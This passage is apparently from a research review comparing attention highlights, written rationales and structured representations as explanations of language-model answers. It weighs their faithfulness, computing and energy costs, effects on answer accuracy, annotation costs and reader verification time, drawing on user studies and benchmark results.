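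The differences in the table are in the direction the researchers expected, and people used the fewest wrong verdicts after seeing an explanation of uncertainty. But Warren and colleagues planned the sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study can't rule out a smaller one. Eight claims are also a narrow basis for conclusions about fact-checking in general. The researchers edited some explanations to adjust their structure and length and to mention the influential pieces of text, which made them tidier than raw model output.

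Convenience probably explains much of why people read the evidence. In an earlier question-answering study that Warren and colleagues describe, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a language model listed its sources, but they opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. Merely seeing a reputable source may therefore have affected their judgment. When Warren and colleagues removed the source names, some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. Readers may still judge easily opened evidence by superficial features. Even carefully checking a rationale against the documents shows only whether it is grounded, not whether it is faithful.

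### Comparing all three forms

Li and Du's volunteers compared all three forms on the same questions, but the explanations probably didn't all come from the same model. The answers and graphs came from GPT-3.5, whose attention weights users can't access, and Li and Du don't name the model behind the attention highlights. The volunteers also only said which explanations they preferred. Lamm and colleagues compared a highlight with a structured explanation on the same answers, but had no group that read a rationale. Bansal and colleagues used highlights for reviews and written arguments for logic questions, so any difference between those forms could come from the tasks.

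A direct comparison would use one open-weight model and a fixed set of its right and wrong answers. Researchers would extract an attention highlight, a rationale and a structured representation for each answer, and test all three for faithfulness before showing them to participants. Every participant would see the passage and the calibrated confidence score. Three groups would also see one form of explanation each, and a control group would see none.

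A fifth group should read rationales that a different model wrote for the same answers. If this group decided as well as the group that read the original model's rationales, the benefit would not depend on the rationale coming from the model that gave the answer. The QED study barely detected its main effect with nearly 120 people per group, so five groups would require about 600 participants. The new study should preferably also include more than 50 wrong answers.

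## What each form of explanation costs

An attention map takes little computation beyond that needed for the answer, whereas a model has to generate a rationale or a structured representation. Explanations can also reduce accuracy, require annotation work and take up readers' time. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured the text and energy a language model used on mathematics problems with its thinking mode on and off. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) timed people checking worked solutions. The table combines these results with those of other studies.

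| Cost | Attention highlight | Rationale | Structured representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Cohen-Wang and colleagues: under half a forward pass | *Where Does the Energy Go?*: 21% to 75% more tokens with thinking on | Li and Du: one or two extra calls per passage |
| Answer accuracy | Unchanged if the system only displays the map | Wiegreffe and colleagues: 69.2% → 64.8% on CoS-E | Lamm and colleagues: 73.4% → 74.5% with QED training |
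| Annotation | Cohen-Wang and colleagues: 2,000 training examples, no human explanations | No price found | Wolfson and colleagues: $0.40 per question decomposition |
| Coverage | No figure found | No figure found | Lamm and colleagues: 77% of questions with a valid short answer |
| Reader's time per item | No figure found | Zhou and colleagues: 64.7 seconds | Zhou and colleagues: 57.9 seconds |

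The tasks and models differ, so the figures in a row don't rank the forms.

### Computing for a question with ten passages

HotpotQA supplies ten passages per question. In the sample that Li and colleagues used, they averaged 940 words and 51 sentences in total, or about 1,250 tokens at four tokens to three words. A forward pass is one run of the model over such an input. The extra work for each kind of explanation would be:

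| Explanation | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Map from one chosen attention head | None, if the system kept the weights |
| AT2, which weights all the heads | Less than half a forward pass |
| Removing one passage at a time | 10 forward passes |
| Removing one sentence at a time | 51 forward passes |
| Fitting a model to random ablations | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| Rationale of 200 tokens | 200 tokens, generated one after another |
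| Semantic graph, entities first and then relations | 20 calls, up to 6,000 tokens |

Fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't store the full set of attention weights, so the system must recompute them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included this step in their timing of AT2. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model. It saves computation overall after about 2,000 answers if the alternative is 32 ablations per answer, or after about 6,700 if the alternative is removing ten passages one at a time.

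The rationale requires less arithmetic than the ablations but may take longer. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, writing 200 tokens takes 16% as many operations as one pass over the passages. But the model must write tokens one at a time, whereas it can run all ten ablations at once. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) measured 9.7 milliseconds per token of written reasoning on one RTX 3090 graphics card. At that rate, the rationale would take about 2 seconds. *MLSYSIM* (2026) models a much larger system, Llama-3 70B on H100 hardware, and its figures imply about 43 milliseconds per token, or nearly 9 seconds. Memory speed limits generation in that model, so the operation count understates how long the rationale takes.

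Li and Du limited each extraction to 300 tokens. They gave the model only the passages needed for the answer, usually two for HotpotQA, so they made far fewer calls than a system processing all ten would. At 9.7 milliseconds per token, generating 6,000 tokens for ten passages would take 58 seconds in sequence, or about 6 seconds if the system processed the passages in parallel. The extraction prompts don't contain the question, so the owner of a fixed document collection could build the graphs once and reuse them. The answering model would still have to read up to 3,000 extra tokens per question.

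### When removing sentences is worth the computing

Li and colleagues compared the speed and accuracy of several methods on MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset with an average of 93.6 sentences per question. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and measures the change in the model's word probabilities. The others were ContextCite, which fits a simple model to 32 or 256 random ablations, and two methods that score individual tokens. ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate on average at finding the annotated source sentence, and up to three times faster.

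ARC-JSD's speed advantage over ContextCite depends on the length of the text. On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD needs about 94 passes. ContextCite needs 2.7 times as many with 256 ablations and only a third as many with 32, but the results with 32 were less accurate. Li and colleagues' formulas square ContextCite's number of ablations, which would make the 256-ablation version require 7.5 times as much computation, but the unsquared number fits the threefold saving they report. On TyDi QA, whose passages average 4.8 sentences, removing every sentence in turn takes only about five passes.

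As with AttnAttrib, agreement with the annotated sentences is only weak evidence of faithfulness. But removing sentences, unlike ranking them by attention, measures how much the answer depended on each one. If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no evidence passage.

*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed to remove sources one at a time, for instance by using a smaller model as a stand-in or by examining only some of the sources closely. In its experiments, these shortcuts reduced faithfulness. A smaller model may also rely on different passages than the model that gave the answer.

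### What step-by-step reasoning adds

Thinking mode uses more energy mainly because the model writes more. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, energy per token differed by less than 0.4% with thinking on and off. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, thinking raised the average per problem from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens and from 178 to 313 kilojoules. On the easier MATH-500 problems, the average rose from 1,488 to 1,800 tokens and from 44 to 54 kilojoules. The model probably still writes out its steps with thinking off, since it averages nearly 1,500 tokens even on MATH-500. Reasoning must therefore add more energy relative to a bare answer than these differences show.

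The differences are larger between models. On 500 of the hardest questions from the MATH benchmark, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as other models and took up to 10 times as long, but made far fewer errors. Some of the extra cost may come from the models' sizes and prices rather than the length of their reasoning.

Delays on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to delays in looking up facts. *FinRetrieval* (2026) tested systems that retrieve financial data. Reasoning mode increased the median response time of OpenAI's system from 9.9 to 31.2 seconds, but the Claude and Google systems took only about 1.2 times as long. Each system's token use rose by no more than a fifth, so a developer can't estimate the delay from token counts alone.

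Whether to count reasoning tokens as a cost of explanation depends on why the model reasons. *Exstill* (2026) reports DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1-Flash, whose average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% at a higher effort setting that used about 2.5 times as many tokens. If a developer already pays for those tokens to get better answers, showing the reasoning adds almost no cost. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so a customer may pay for reasoning that the company doesn't show in full.

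### When explaining changes the answer's accuracy

Wolfson and colleagues used question decompositions in two ways on HotpotQA, with opposite effects on accuracy. A standard BERT model that had to find its own passages had an F1 of 43.3. A system that followed a parser's decompositions and answered one step at a time had an F1 of only 37.7. When the researchers used the steps only to find passages and let the standard model answer the whole question, F1 rose to 49.3.

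Errors accumulate across steps, which explains part of the drop. If a system gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. The step-by-step system scored 44.6 with human-written decompositions, so the parser caused much of the loss. The comparison was also somewhat unfair, because the system's reading model wasn't trained on HotpotQA and the system couldn't carry out the yes-or-no steps that 9.4% of the questions needed.

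The more accurate version gives a weaker explanation because its decomposition shows how the system searched for passages, but the standard model then answered the question as a whole. A designer who wants the displayed steps to determine the answer would have to use the less accurate system.

QED training improved accuracy without this trade-off. Lamm and colleagues added 5,154 explanations to 91,632 question-answering examples and gained 1.1 points, which removed about 4% of the errors. Because the answer doesn't depend on the explanation, a developer could keep this gain without displaying explanations. The best answers and the best explanations came from different learning rates, so one trained model may not produce both.

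An attention highlight can also improve answers if the system uses it to shorten the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the HotpotQA passages that AT2 scored highest and asked the question again. This improved the answers more than choosing passages by averaged attention or 32 ablations. It added less computation than one forward pass, not counting generating the answer again.

In the successful cases, the explanation helped the model find relevant text or ignore irrelevant text. A solver also helped Codex with calculations it couldn't do reliably. Accuracy fell when the system had to answer through a step it performed badly, such as writing a rationale on CoS-E before choosing an answer, or translating general knowledge into a logic program. A developer should therefore measure how often a model gets the intermediate step right before requiring it to answer through its explanation.

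### Annotation and coverage

Three of QED's authors annotated all 8,991 of its examples. They sorted each into one of three categories: the answer has a QED explanation, the answer is valid but has no QED explanation, or the passage contains no valid short answer. On 100 examples that all three annotated, they agreed on an average of 73.9% of these classifications. Agreement between pairs ranged from 68.1% to 81.2%, partly because one annotator was more conservative about whether a single sentence justified the answer.

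That disagreement also affects the coverage figure. Lamm and colleagues report that QED could explain 77% of the questions with a valid short answer, but the share was 75% in the training data and 85% in the development data. About a tenth of the examples had no valid short answer, so QED covered roughly 69% of the whole sample. The sample excluded answers in tables, and the one-sentence rule excludes most genuine multi-hop questions, so coverage is likely to be lower on harder material.

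Decompositions were easier to obtain from people without special training. Wolfson and colleagues paid 64 crowd workers $0.40 per question, or about $12 an hour, which implies two minutes per question. At that price, the 83,978 decompositions cost about $33,600, plus the cost of testing the workers and having experts review more than 9,000 of their annotations. Experts judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 correct. That figure doesn't show that the decompositions were more reliable than QED's classifications, because the 73.9% measures agreement rather than correctness, and two people can write different decompositions that are both correct.

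People can write a rationale for almost any question without special notation, but the noise in the CoS-E rationales shows that rationales need quality control. I found no comparable price for crowd-written rationales and no figure for the hours QED's experts spent.

Prompting has removed much of the need for annotation. Li and Du used only four worked examples for each kind of extraction and two for answering. AT2 needs no human explanations. But testers still need human annotations to measure agreement with people. Developers who rely on prompting also still have to check how often the generated explanations are wrong.

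The broad coverage of rationales is also a drawback, because a model can write a fluent rationale even for an answer it reached by the first-name rule. A QED system could decline to explain an answer that no single sentence supports. A developer may prefer this if a missing explanation warns the user to check the answer.

### The reader's time

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 125 people to one of four displays and gave each of them ten solutions to school mathematics problems. The participants had to decide whether each solution was correct and identify the faulty step if it wasn't.

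| Display | Seconds per problem | Error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 64.7 | 73.5% |
| Text with colours and step-by-step controls | about 60 | 80.6% |
| Code-like steps with controls | about 60 | 82.5% |
| Interactive graph | 57.9 | 85.6% |

Participants with the graph were about 7 seconds (10%) faster than those with plain text and found more errors. But adding colours and controls to the text saved nearly 5 of those seconds, so most of the time saved can't be credited to the graph structure. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by improving how a rationale is displayed. Of the 500 solutions in the study's pool, 450 had planted errors, so people may take a different amount of time when most solutions are right.

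These problems had no accompanying passages, so the times don't include looking for evidence, which could take much longer. At 240 words a minute, a typical silent reading speed, ten HotpotQA passages would take about four minutes to read and an average sentence about 5 seconds. Highlighting the two supporting sentences could therefore save almost all of those four minutes, while a rationale without references leaves the reader to search for them. But if the highlight omits a sentence that changes the answer, the reader has to search the full text for it.

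A graph can save readers time only if it is selective. Ten graphs at Li and Du's limit would contain 3,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the passages. Showing only the triples that seem to support the answer would make the graph easier to read, but the system would need a reliable way to choose them. Readers also need to check the triples against the text, because the model may have extracted them incorrectly.

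A shorter reading time may also mean that people are checking less. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, participants who saw a rationale were less likely to open all the evidence. I found no study that timed people checking the same answers against the same passages with each of the three forms of explanation. Such a study should also record which evidence people open and how many wrong answers they accept.
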